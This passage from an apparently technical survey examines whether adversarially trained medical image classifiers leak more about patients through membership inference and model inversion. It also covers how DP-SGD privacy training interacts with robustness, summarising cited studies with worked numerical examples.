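5. Train a small network from random parameters with TRADES as a baseline. If neither pretrained network beats it under attack, use the small one. (Scans: Mouton and colleagues, on small images.)
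6. Use the 200 validation scans to compare a handful of settings by robust accuracy averaged over the two classes. Trying dozens would mostly reward luck. In particular, reject any model that puts nearly every scan in one class. (Scans.)
7. Run AutoAttack once on the 400 test scans, at each grey level up to the budget and at twice the budget. Report accuracy for each class at every level, and repeat the test on scans from another machine if the hospital has any. (Scans: weaker attacks have overstated robustness on retinal photographs, and networks that did well on familiar scans have failed on altered ones.)

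## Does robust training reveal more about the people in the data?

A hospital that uses this method trains without differential privacy, so nothing formally limits what the model reveals about its patients. Adversarial training may increase the leakage, because the network has to fit every scan and many slightly altered versions of it. Most of the evidence concerns membership inference, where the attacker must already have a copy of the person's image.

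### From a confidence threshold to the likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest attack relies on a model usually being surer about images it trained on. The attacker submits a child's X-ray, reads the probability that the model gives to the true label, and answers "member" if it is at least τ. If half of the images in the test are members, the attack's accuracy is

$$A = \frac12 + \frac12\Big(\Pr[p \ge \tau \mid \text{member}] - \Pr[p \ge \tau \mid \text{non-member}]\Big),$$

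where $p$ is the model's confidence in the true label. If 80% of the training X-rays and 50% of other X-rays pass the threshold, the attacker is right 65% of the time. Guessing gives 50%.

An even simpler attack guesses that an image was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. Overfitting helps this attack directly, because its accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the model's training and test accuracy. If the model is 100% accurate on its training images and 80% accurate on new ones, the attack is 60% accurate. The model's confidence usually reveals more, since a model can classify both training and new images correctly but be more confident about the training images.

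A single threshold treats all images alike, although any competent model will be confident about a textbook case of pneumonia. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, asks how models behave on one particular image:

1. Collect images like the hospital's and train many "shadow models" that imitate the hospital's model. Half of them train on the X-ray in question and half do not.
2. Convert each shadow model's confidence $p$ in the true label to $\log(p/(1-p))$, which spreads out the values near 100%.
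3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that saw the X-ray and another to the rest.
4. Submit the X-ray to the hospital's model and divide the height of the first curve at the resulting value by the height of the second. A large ratio points to membership.

Suppose the hospital's model is 99% confident, which is 4.6 in log-odds. For an unusual X-ray, the curves might centre on 4.5 for models trained on it and 1.5 for models trained without it, each with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the curves' heights at 4.6 is then about 120, which is strong evidence of membership. For a textbook case, both curves might centre on 4.5, and the same 99% confidence would be no evidence of membership.

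Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* that LiRA gained little from more than 64 shadow models. Suitable data is harder to get than enough shadow models, because the shadow models have to learn from images like the hospital's. As with substitute models, the scarcity of such images hinders an outsider but not an attacker with its own archive. Experiments usually assume an attacker with an archive, because they take the attacker's images from the same dataset as the target's.

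An attack's average accuracy can also hide the risk to individuals. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested attacks on an ordinary network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When each attack could wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members, LiRA found 10.3% of the members. An attack that used a single confidence threshold found about 0.1%, no better than chance, although its AUC was 0.60.

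### Six robust training methods

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compares ordinary training with six robust methods. Three of them train on attacked images: standard adversarial training with PGD, TRADES, and a distributional variant that penalizes the attacker for larger changes instead of setting a fixed limit. The other three, called "verifiable" methods, calculate an upper bound on the loss over every permitted change and train the network to lower that bound.

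The researchers used 1,900 photographs of 38 faces, 60,000 pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except on the clothes, where it was 0.1, or about 25/255. Their attacks used a confidence threshold but applied it to different versions of the image. The first used the unaltered image. The second ran PGD on the image and used the model's confidence in the altered copy. Against verifiable models, a third used the guaranteed worst-case confidence. These are the results of the most successful attack on each model:

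| Training method | Faces | Clothes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.85% | 57.12% | 57.43% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 68.83% | 64.49% | 75.67% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 64.07% | 59.49% | 67.16% |
| TRADES | 65.59% | 58.83% | 67.08% |
| Verifiable, duality | 64.48% | 50.58% | not tested |
| Verifiable, abstract interpretation | 67.05% | 50.79% | not tested |
| Verifiable, interval bounds | 76.05% | 52.67% | not tested |

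All six methods leaked more about the training data than ordinary training did on the face images, and the three that train on attacked images leaked more on every dataset. The verifiable methods leaked less on the clothing images, where they classified only 75% to 90% of their own training images correctly, because a model that barely fits its training data reveals little about it.

Song and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on the true answers, which a real attacker would have to estimate, for example with shadow models. On the other hand, LiRA did not exist yet, and their averages combine classes with very different results. A refined attack on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network used a separate altered copy of each photograph for every wrong class, and its accuracy ranged from 68.88% for one class to 90.57% for another.

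### Why robust training leaks more

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for every image within the perturbation budget of each training image. As in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, it succeeds much better on those images than on new ones. Under PGD attack, Song and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 96.08% of its training photographs but only 46.61% of the test photographs. An attacker who runs PGD on a photograph and answers "member" if the network still classifies it correctly would be right 74.7% of the time, almost as often as with the best threshold. This method doesn't work against an ordinary network, because PGD fools it on training and test photographs alike.

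Further experiments support this explanation. When Song and colleagues adversarially altered only half of the training photographs during training, the best attack for identifying training photographs was 67.20% accurate, compared with 75.67% when they altered them all. They also removed 60 photographs from the training set, ten at a time, and retrained. The robust network's confidence in the missing photographs changed more than the ordinary network's, so single records had more influence on it. Larger networks also leaked more, because they could fit more of the altered images.

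Leakage also grew with the perturbation budget. Attack accuracy was 66.54% after training at 2/255, 72.43% at 4/255 and 75.67% at 8/255. A hospital that chooses 2/255 for its X-rays therefore also reduces its privacy risk compared with a larger budget, although the model trained at 2/255 still leaked clearly more than the ordinary one.

### Does a small dataset change the answer?

Robust models do not always leak more about their training data. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) studies the loss gap, which is the average loss on new images minus the average loss on training images. Under simplifying assumptions, the attacker's average advantage grows with this gap.

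Hayes calculated the gap for a Gaussian model much like Schmidt and colleagues', with pixel averages of $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in the two classes and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For a perturbation budget $r$ smaller than $\mu$, adversarial training has the larger gap once the number of training images $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\mu+r}{\mu-r}\right).$$

In the earlier example with $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 7.5$ and $r = 0.25$, the limit is about 57 scans. With 50 scans, the robust model's gap is very slightly smaller than the ordinary model's. With 200 scans, the robust model's gap is about one and a half times as large as the ordinary model's.

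At $r = 2\mu$, adversarial training has the smaller gap for any number of images. But a perturbation that large can turn the average normal scan into the average pneumonia scan, so a radiologist would change the diagnosis too. Hayes concedes that such images should no longer be called "adversarial examples" and claims only that the training procedure can protect privacy.

Experiments with a realistic perturbation budget are more useful to a hospital. Hayes trained ordinary and robust ResNet-18 networks on parts of CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8/255 for the robust ones. The attacker guessed that a photograph was in the training set if the network's loss on it fell below a threshold estimated from a separate model. With 200 to 500 training photographs, the robust networks leaked less than the ordinary ones. As the training set grew, leakage fell for both, but faster for the ordinary networks,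 so the robust ones eventually leaked more.

Those small sets had 20 to 50 photographs per class. A hospital with 780 breast ultrasounds comes close to that range, but one with 4,708 chest X-rays is well outside it. Even within that range, a robust model can leak less than an ordinary one and still expose many patients, because both kinds of network leaked most when they had the fewest images.

### Can an attacker reconstruct images from a robust model?

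In a basic model inversion attack, the attacker needs no copy of the person's image. They start from a plain grey picture and change its pixels step by step to raise the model's score for a chosen class. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Robust or Private?* on three CIFAR-10 networks, one of them adversarially trained. The ordinary network of the same design classified the picture as a bird within three steps, but the picture was mostly meaningless patterns. The attack on the robust network took 1,136 steps and produced a recognisable bird.

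The attack on the ordinary network had found an adversarial example. Almost any starting picture has one nearby, and the optimisation stops there before a recognisable image forms. Adversarial training removes many of these nearby examples, so the attack has to add real features of a bird to raise the score. The reconstructions from the robust network were also closer to their nearest training photograph, at an average distance of 82.4 compared with 97.1 for the ordinary network of the same design. But the comparison is rough, because Mejia and colleagues attacked only one robust network and picked each nearest photograph using the attacked network's own features.

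Two papers from one team at Dartmouth College tested the question again in 2026 with much stronger attacks on face-recognition networks, where each class is one person. The attacker has the network's weights and an image generator trained on other people's faces, and adjusts the generator's input until the network classifies the generated face as the target person. An independent classifier then checks whether the face shows that person.

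In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) challenged the idea that memorisation makes inversion possible. They trained one network on randomly shuffled names, and it memorised 99.6% of its training images, yet the reconstructions failed. They trained another after deleting 97.8% of the pixels from each photograph, and the attack still recovered the right person 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary network with about the same clean accuracy.

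One hypothesis is that an attacker can reconstruct faces from a network that relies on stable, visible features, but not from one that relies on the fragile patterns that adversarial examples exploit. Across three existing privacy defences, robust accuracy at very small perturbation budgets strongly predicted leakage, with an R² of about 0.95. One defence reduced successful reconstructions from 88.2% to 19.0%, but its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0005, about an eighth of a grey level, fell from 89.9% to zero.

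To test the cause directly, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They altered each photograph slightly until the network misidentified it as someone else, then trained the network to label it as that person, much as Mouton and colleagues did with medical images. Across ten networks, half of them trained this way, the rate of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. A hospital that wants robustness cannot use this defence, because it works by making the network less robust.

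If this explanation is right, adversarially trained networks should leak the most. At first they seemed not to. In the second paper, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, applied the earlier formula to 32 networks that the team had not used to fit it, and adversarially trained ones leaked far less than it predicted. They suspected the measurement. They gave the attack a different loss function and a ten times larger step size, and separately replaced the judging classifier with an adversarially trained one. These are the shares of successful reconstructions for ResNet-152 networks on two sets of celebrity photographs:

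| Dataset | Training | Standard attack and judge | Strongest attack, standard judge | Standard attack, robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Ordinary | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| FaceScrub | Adversarial, about 2.6/255 | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| FaceScrub | Adversarial, about 8/255 | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 45.9% | 69.5% | 51.8% |
| CelebA | Adversarial, about 0.6/255 | 41.5% | 56.9% | 71.3% |
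| CelebA | Adversarial, about 2.6/255 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 73.4% |

The standard judge measured less leakage from adversarially trained networks than from ordinary ones, even under the strongest attack. The robust judge measured much more on the same pictures. Smith and colleagues do not treat either judge as ground truth, but they argue that the standard one misses visible facial structure. This is plausible, though a robust judge may also give higher scores to pictures made from features like its own.

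A third measure, the distance between the reconstructions and the real photographs according to a face-recognition system, gives mixed results. On FaceScrub, under the strongest attack, the ordinary network's reconstructions were closest to the real faces. On CelebA, those from the network with weaker adversarial training were slightly closer.

The two papers agree that fragile features protect faces from reconstruction, but they differ on how far the rule extends. Torp and colleagues limited it to defences that do not interfere with the attack's gradients, whereas Smith and colleagues conclude that it covers those defences and adversarial training too. The second paper's statistical support is weaker than the first's. Its formula explained about 32% of the variation among those 32 networks at first, 60% after the team refitted it on 16 networks, and 74% with the stronger attacks and the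 robust judge.

A pneumonia classifier has only two classes, each covering thousands of children, so an attacker who inverts it should mostly obtain a typical pneumonia X-ray. Inversion is a greater privacy risk in face recognition, where each class is one person. The hospital therefore has more reason to worry about membership inference than about inversion, unless it trains a model to recognise individual patients.

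### Leakage after transfer learning

Song and colleagues' results are hard to apply to a hospital that starts from a pretrained network, because pretraining usually reduces leakage. The network already has general features, so it has less to learn from the private images. To test how much an attacker can still find out, Bai and colleagues took two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k (the larger version of ImageNet), fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the lymph-node images of PatchCamelyon, and compared a range of membership attacks.

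For most attacks, success fell steadily as the number of images per class rose, and LiRA was the strongest attack in most settings. Training only the final layer did not protect the data noticeably better than training small added modules or all layers. The paper concludes that a developer can choose among these options based on accuracy.

LiRA was the strongest attack except on PatchCamelyon, where the inverse Hessian attack did considerably better with many training images. That attack's success also did not fall steadily as the training set grew. It uses the model's weights and assumes that the attacker knows every training record except the one in question. Hardly any outsider knows that much, but differential privacy protects even against such an attacker. Tissue images differ a lot from the photographs used in pretraining, and Bai and colleagues suggest that in such cases this attack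 may reveal weaknesses that others miss. A hospital that tests only with LiRA could therefore underestimate the leakage. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, so it cannot show how much adversarial fine-tuning would add to the leakage.

### How threatening are these attacks in practice?

Jebreel and Sánchez think that researchers have overstated the danger. They object that earlier tests attacked overconfident models, set the attacker's threshold using the target model's own training data, and assumed that half of the candidates were members. If only a share π of the candidates are members, the probability that a flagged person really is one equals

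$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the share of members that the attack finds and FPR the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last column applies the formula with one member among ten candidates.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Members found | Flagged images that are members |
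|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.63% | 10.27% | 92% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.09% | 2.72% | 75% |
| With those measures and a pretrained network | 97.00% | 0.52% | 37% |

The measures against overfitting included altering the training images in various ways and using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. These measures improved accuracy and also reduced leakage.

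Suppose 47,080 children had chest X-rays and 4,708 of them are in the training data. At these rates, an attack on the ordinary model would correctly flag about 483 children as being in the training data and wrongly flag 42. With a pretrained network, it would correctly flag about 25 and still wrongly flag 42. A real attacker would do somewhat worse, because thresholds from shadow models did not transfer precisely. Repeated runs also flagged different records, so one test cannot reliably identify the patients most at risk.

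In a companion paper, *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) set conditions an attack must meet to be a genuine threat. Among other things, it has to work on an accurate model whose training accuracy is at most ten percentage points above its test accuracy. When one in ten candidates is a member of the training data, at least 95% of the people the attack flags must be members. It should also take less computation than training the model. They conclude that existing attacks are a weak threat and that defending against them can reduce accuracy needlessly.

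Their argument is less reassuring for robust medical models. Song and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a gap of 12.7 points between training and test accuracy, and the gap was almost 50 points under attack. The network therefore fails the condition on overfitting, and a hospital that uses standard adversarial training may get a similar model. Shadow models also take less computation to train on a few thousand scans than on large collections, although an attacker who imitates a robust model has to use adversarial training for each one.

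The 95% requirement is also open to dispute. Jebreel and colleagues accept that if the training data come from patients with a rare disease, membership alone can reveal a diagnosis. An insurer could then act on a result that raises the probability of membership from 10% to 37%, even though the patient could plausibly deny being in the data. But the insurer would need the patient's scan, and somebody who has the scan may already know the diagnosis.

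None of these studies measured leakage from an adversarially trained medical model. A hospital can run the comparison before it releases anything. It would train an ordinary and a robust version on the same patients, keep other patients out of both, and run LiRA twice on each version, once on the original scans and once on copies altered with PGD. The number of patients left out limits how low a false-positive rate the hospital can measure. With one scan from each of 1,000 such patients, a single false positive gives a rate of 0.1%, so 1% would be a more stable choice.

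## Can a model be both differentially private and robust?

Running LiRA and similar attacks on a trained model shows only what current attacks can reveal. A hospital that wants a privacy guarantee has to train with differential privacy, which for neural networks nearly always means DP-SGD. Researchers disagree about whether differentially private training makes robustness harder to achieve, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in their training settings and the attacks they used.

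### DP-SGD step by step

DP-SGD limits how much a single record can change the model in one training step, then adds random noise of a similar size. For example, a model with two parameters might be trained with a clipping bound $C$ of 1 and a noise multiplier $\sigma$ of 1.

1. Draw a random batch, in which every X-ray has the same small chance of appearing. Suppose it contains three.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each X-ray separately, say (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0).
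3. Clip. A gradient longer than $C$ shrinks to length $C$ and keeps its direction. The first one has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The other two are shorter than 1 and stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, which gives (0.3, 1.2), and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each number. If the noise happens to be 0.5 and −0.7, the result is (0.8, 0.5).
5. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters. With a learning rate of 0.1, they change by about −0.027 and −0.017.
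6. Repeat with a new batch. An accounting method adds up the privacy cost of all the steps and gives the final ε and δ.

In symbols, one update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left[\sum_{i \in B_t} \mathrm{clip}_C\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_i, y_i)\big) + \sigma C z_t\right], \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B_t$ the batch and $B$ its size.

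If the first X-ray had been missing, the sum in step 4 would have been (−0.3, 0.4) instead of (0.3, 1.2), a difference of length 1. No X-ray, however unusual, can move the sum by more than $C$, and the noise blurs differences of that size. To protect patients who contributed several X-rays, the hospital would have to clip the combined gradient of each patient's images.

The noise does more harm when the dataset is small, because each record appears in batches more often and training then needs more noise for the same privacy budget. With batches of 256, each of 4,708 X-rays has a 5.4% chance of appearing in a given batch, compared with 0.2% for each record in a collection of 150,000.

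The noise also harms large networks more. For $p$ trainable parameters, the noise vector has a length of about $\sigma C\sqrt{p}$. With $\sigma = C = 1$, that is about 3,300 for the 11 million parameters of ResNet-18, while the sum of 256 clipped gradients has a length of at most 256. If the hospital trains only a final layer with 4,098 parameters, the noise has a length of about 64. Part of the noise cancels over time because its direction is random at every step, but pretrained features and a small trainable layer still make private training easier.

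### Where the attacked copies fit in

Adversarial training adds altered copies of each patient's X-ray. If DP-SGD treated an original and its ten copies as eleven separate records, one patient's data could change the gradient sum by up to eleven times the amount the noise is calibrated to hide.

Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, avoid this by averaging the gradients of all versions of a record before clipping. If $g_i^0$ is the gradient for the original X-ray and $g_i^1, \dots, g_i^K$ are the gradients for its copies, record $i$ contributes

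$$\mathrm{clip}_C\left(\frac{g_i^0 + g_i^1 + \dots + g_i^K}{K+1}\right).$$

Suppose the clipping limit is 1, the original X-ray has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), and its attacked copy has (3, 4). Their average, (1.65, 2.2), has length 2.75, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Clipping the two gradients separately and then adding them would give (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5 and exceeds the limit.

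The attack creates an adversarial copy of an X-ray using only that X-ray and the model's current parameters. The privacy guarantee already covers those parameters, so the attack adds no further dependence on other patients' data. The hospital can therefore use any number of attack steps, or add a penalty like the one in TRADES, without weakening the guarantee. Batch normalisation would break this argument because it makes each X-ray's gradient depend on the rest of the batch. This rules out the dual batch normalisation that preserved clean accuracy on large X-ray collections. Training also becomes slower because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every record in addition to the attack steps.

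### Evidence that private training weakens robustness

Most studies have examined only how DP-SGD affects robustness without adversarial training. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained a small network on MNIST handwritten digits with and without DP-SGD, at a privacy budget below 5. Clean accuracy was 96.53% with privacy and 99.14% without. Under 40 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), accuracy fell to 60.89% for the private network and 80.44% for the ordinary one, widening the gap from under 3 percentage points to almost 20.

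The private network was also less accurate on images with corruptions that were not designed to fool it. Its accuracy averaged 74.73% across many kinds of corruption, compared with 90.72% for the ordinary network. On brightened images, the private network's accuracy was 27.62% and the ordinary network's was 96.71%. This is a concern for a hospital that expects a new scanner, although results on digits are a weak guide to results on X-rays.

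With large clipping bounds, however, accuracy under a single-step gradient attack stopped falling as the attack grew stronger, and it levelled off at a higher value with larger bounds. Tursynbek and colleagues took this as a sign that a model can sometimes be both private and robust.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found a less welcome explanation, that gradient masking can make a private model look more robust than it is. They trained two small networks on MNIST, one of their own design and one based on LeNet, a classic digit classifier. On their own design, PGD stalled after about ten steps when the clipping bound was 10 and the noise multiplier was 2 or 3. They then used the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from an image that already fools the model and moves towards the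 original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. The table shows how often the attack fooled the networks within an ℓ2 distance of 1, on images they had classified correctly.

| Training | Own design | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 27.5% |
| DP-SGD, $C = 1$, $\sigma = 1.3$ | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| DP-SGD, $C = 10$, $\sigma = 1.3$ | 86.9% | 57.2% |
| DP-SGD, $C = 10$, $\sigma = 2$ | 98.3% | 65.2% |
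| DP-SGD, $C = 10$, $\sigma = 3$ | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The networks that PGD had struggled with were the easiest to fool. This is gradient masking, which Croce and Hein had found in other defences. In the private networks, more gradients were exactly zero and the rest could be very large, so they gave gradient attacks little useful direction.

Boenisch and colleagues could also produce the effect on purpose. With a noise multiplier of 2 and clipping bounds of 5 to 7, a strong gradient-based attack needed larger changes to fool the networks on every image than it needed against the ordinary network. But the boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, fooled them on 80.7% to 95.3% of images within a distance of 1. Testing with only the gradient-based attack would have made these networks look more robust than the ordinary one.

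With a clipping bound of 1, the harm to robustness was small, and at an ℓ2 distance of 2 the private networks were somewhat harder to fool than the ordinary ones (70.9% against 83.2% for the paper's own design). The results show that the clipping bound strongly affects robustness, but not that DP-SGD always reduces it.

Adversarial examples also transferred better from ordinary networks to private ones than from private networks to ordinary ones. An outsider who attacks the hospital's private model through a substitute therefore doesn't need to train the substitute with differential privacy.

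### Why noise could help an attacker

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) offers a theory of the harm. In the linear classifier that opened the discussion of adversarial examples, an attacker's effect on the score was the perturbation budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise from DP-SGD makes the weights larger, which increases the attacker's effect without improving the diagnosis.

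Xu and Chen proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, on artificial images that combine a meaningful patch with a noisy one. Their limit on the loss under attack contains a term that grows with

$$\frac{\sqrt{Td}}{m}\,\sigma_n ,$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps, $d$ the size of a patch, $m$ the number of neurons per class and $\sigma_n$ the privacy noise. The noise adds up like a random walk, so it grows with the square root of the number of steps. At a fixed privacy budget, training for more steps also requires more noise per step.

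The theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, which can rise without the loss itself rising. In the simulations, more noise reduced robustness for some groups of images but not all. Networks were also trained on real images at a privacy budget of 3 and attacked with PGD at 4/255. Their accuracy under attack was 95% on the digits but 3% on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 58%.

They then added empty borders and shrank the result to the original size, so that the digit took up less of the picture. At a padding ratio of 50%, the network still classified 95% of unaltered digits correctly but only 50% under attack. At 75%, the figures were 86% and 1%. Networks that look for small signs of disease in large scans might be similarly easy to fool, even if they still find those signs in unaltered images.

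### Settings that seem to make a private model robust

Bu and Zhang (2022) argue in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* that the harm is not inevitable. Their theory concerns two classes, one compact and one spread out. For example, healthy X-rays might all look alike while pneumonia takes many forms. In ordinary training, the hardest pneumonia cases have the largest gradients and pull the decision boundary close to the healthy cluster. A small attack can then push many healthy X-rays across it.

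Clipping gives every X-ray roughly the same influence on training, which moves the decision boundary further from the healthy cluster. For some perturbation budget, no linear classifier is more robust than this one. But its clean accuracy is lower because it misses more of the varied pneumonia cases.

The noise hardly matters in this argument because Bu and Zhang let the model learn only one number, the position of the boundary. Its weights stay fixed, whereas noise enlarges the weights in Xu and Chen's theory. Both theories can therefore be correct for their own models.

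Bu and Zhang also trained few parameters in their main experiment. They took a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, used DP-SGD to train only a final layer on CIFAR-10 at a privacy budget of 2, and attacked the resulting model with 20 steps of PGD.

| Training of the final layer | Clean accuracy | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, settings tuned for accuracy | 92.87% | 33.21% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
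| Private, settings tuned for robustness | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% | 39.63% |
| Private, adversarial training at 2/255 | 90.46% | 83.83% | 75.56% | 53.61% |
| Not private, settings tuned for accuracy | 94.55% | 59.56% | 15.99% | 0.00% |
| Not private, settings tuned for robustness | 94.29% | 79.79% | 53.56% | 8.14% |
| Not private, adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% | 66.99% |

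The first two rows have the same privacy guarantee and differ only in clipping bound and learning rate, but robust accuracy at 4/255 is 0.16% in one and 68.85% in the other. In a separate run at 2/255, increasing the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 raised clean accuracy by about three points but cut robust accuracy from 81.03% to 26.97%. A higher learning rate also multiplies the noise in the weights. Someone who tunes a private model for clean accuracy alone, as most people do, may choose one that isn't robust without noticing.

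Bu and Zhang emphasise that their private model was 15 points more robust than the non-private one at 4/255, but neither model was adversarially trained. When both were, the private model was 7.5 points less robust at 4/255 and 13 points less robust at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was three points lower. A hospital that wants robustness would use adversarial training in either case, so the second comparison better measures how much robustness and accuracy it would lose by making its model private.

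The robust accuracies in this table are also suspiciously high. Shafahi and colleagues found almost no robustness when they trained a new final layer on ordinary ImageNet features. The non-private final layer in the last row kept 66.99% accuracy at 8/255, about as much as Gowal and colleagues' best network, which was adversarially trained in every layer. One possible explanation is that the attacks changed the stored features that feed the final layer rather than the pixels. The target would then be a linear classifier, against which simple and sophisticated gradient attacks do about equally well. Consistent with this, Bu and Zhang measured 68.85% under both PGD and the improved PGD used in AutoAttack, and 69.73% under a single-step attack. If this explanation is right, the table provides little evidence about robustness to altered images. Someone should repeat the experiment with pixel attacks,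 including one that doesn't use gradients.

Their second experiment gives more reason for doubt. They trained all the layers of a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, with differential privacy to tell whether people in celebrity photographs were smiling.

| ResNet-18 on faces | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget 2 | 80.10% | 1.26% |
| Privacy budget 4 | 85.10% | 0.47% |
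| Privacy budget 8 | 88.48% | 1.03% |
| Not private | 91.91% | 1.19% |

Bu and Zhang conclude that private networks are almost as robust as ordinary ones, but the table cannot show whether privacy reduces robustness, because every network in it failed almost completely on a two-class task. Under a gentler ℓ2 attack, the network with a privacy budget of 2 kept 47.02% accuracy, compared with 66.89% for the non-private one. Bu and Zhang had not tuned the settings for robustness here, so better settings might have helped, but nothing in the experiment suggests that a private network is automatically robust.

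A more cautious option for a hospital is to download a network pretrained for robustness on public photographs, keep its layers fixed and train only the final layer with DP-SGD. The features then get their stability from the pretraining, and DP-SGD adds noise to the updates of only a few thousand weights. Robustness transferred this way was modest even without privacy, and the noise would probably lower it.

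### Guaranteeing privacy and robustness together

Wu and colleagues combined DP-SGD with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. This method also gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer, except with a small probability of error. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with at least a given radius. It does not depend on any attack, so a stalled attack cannot inflate it.

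The vote only works if the model classifies noisy images well, so Wu and colleagues trained on noisy copies of each record and averaged the copies' gradients before clipping. Voting after training uses none of the private data, so it does not affect the privacy budget. The table shows results at a privacy budget of 3, for noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. The digit and clothing networks started from random parameters, and the CIFAR-10 network started from ImageNet pretraining.

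| Training | Digits (MNIST) | Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% | 94.79% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% | 89.74% |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% | 87.61% |
| DP-SGD with attacked copies | 96.0% | 75.9% | 44.3% | 87.89% |

DP-SGD alone raised certified accuracy on the digits and lowered it on the other two datasets, which fits the mixed results of the earlier studies. Adding noisy copies gave a large gain on all three datasets but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points. Attacked copies were hardly better than noisy ones and took much longer to train on. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend noisy copies, but only a few, since more did not help.

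The certified distances are small. On a 32×32 colour image, shifting every value by one grey level amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.25. The ordinary networks in the comparison were not trained on noisy copies, so the table does not show how much the privacy guarantee itself reduces certified accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also found that, after plain DP-SGD, most test digits had small gradients with respect to their pixels, but some had very large ones, and these are probably the easiest to attack. Their explanation is that clipping reduces the influence of unusual training images, so the network never learns them properly. In hospital data, those would often be images of rare diseases.

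### Is web data public, and do tests on photographs carry over?

Nearly all the private models with good accuracy were pretrained on public data, a practice Tramèr and colleagues question on two grounds. First, data can be harmful even if it is accessible online. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' chat messages with a very strict privacy budget of 0.1. A user types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company is hypothetical, but GPT-2 did memorise this man's number from its pretraining data. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the chat messages, but Peter W. would be unlikely to consider the model private.

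Image collections have similar problems. ImageNet contains pictures of children and nudity, and the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection after people found offensive pictures in it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm even if its training data was already online, because it spreads the information further, much as someone can cause harm by collecting and republishing scattered personal details that were already public. They also worry that people who see "private" models leak will stop trusting differential privacy, including where it protects all the data, as in a census.

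A hospital can still use such a network if it clearly states that the guarantee covers only its own patients. Tramèr and colleagues also raise the privacy concern that the best pretrained models are so large that users must send their data to a cloud service. That matters less here, because an X-ray classifier with 50 million parameters runs easily on a hospital's own computer.

Their second objection is that we may learn little about sensitive data from tests on CIFAR-10. Every CIFAR-10 class is also among ImageNet's thousand classes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet with labels can already recognize cats and aeroplanes, and private training only has to adapt it to low-resolution pictures. The objection applies to Bu and Zhang's main experiment and to Wu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. Their other datasets, digits and clothes, are no closer to medicine.

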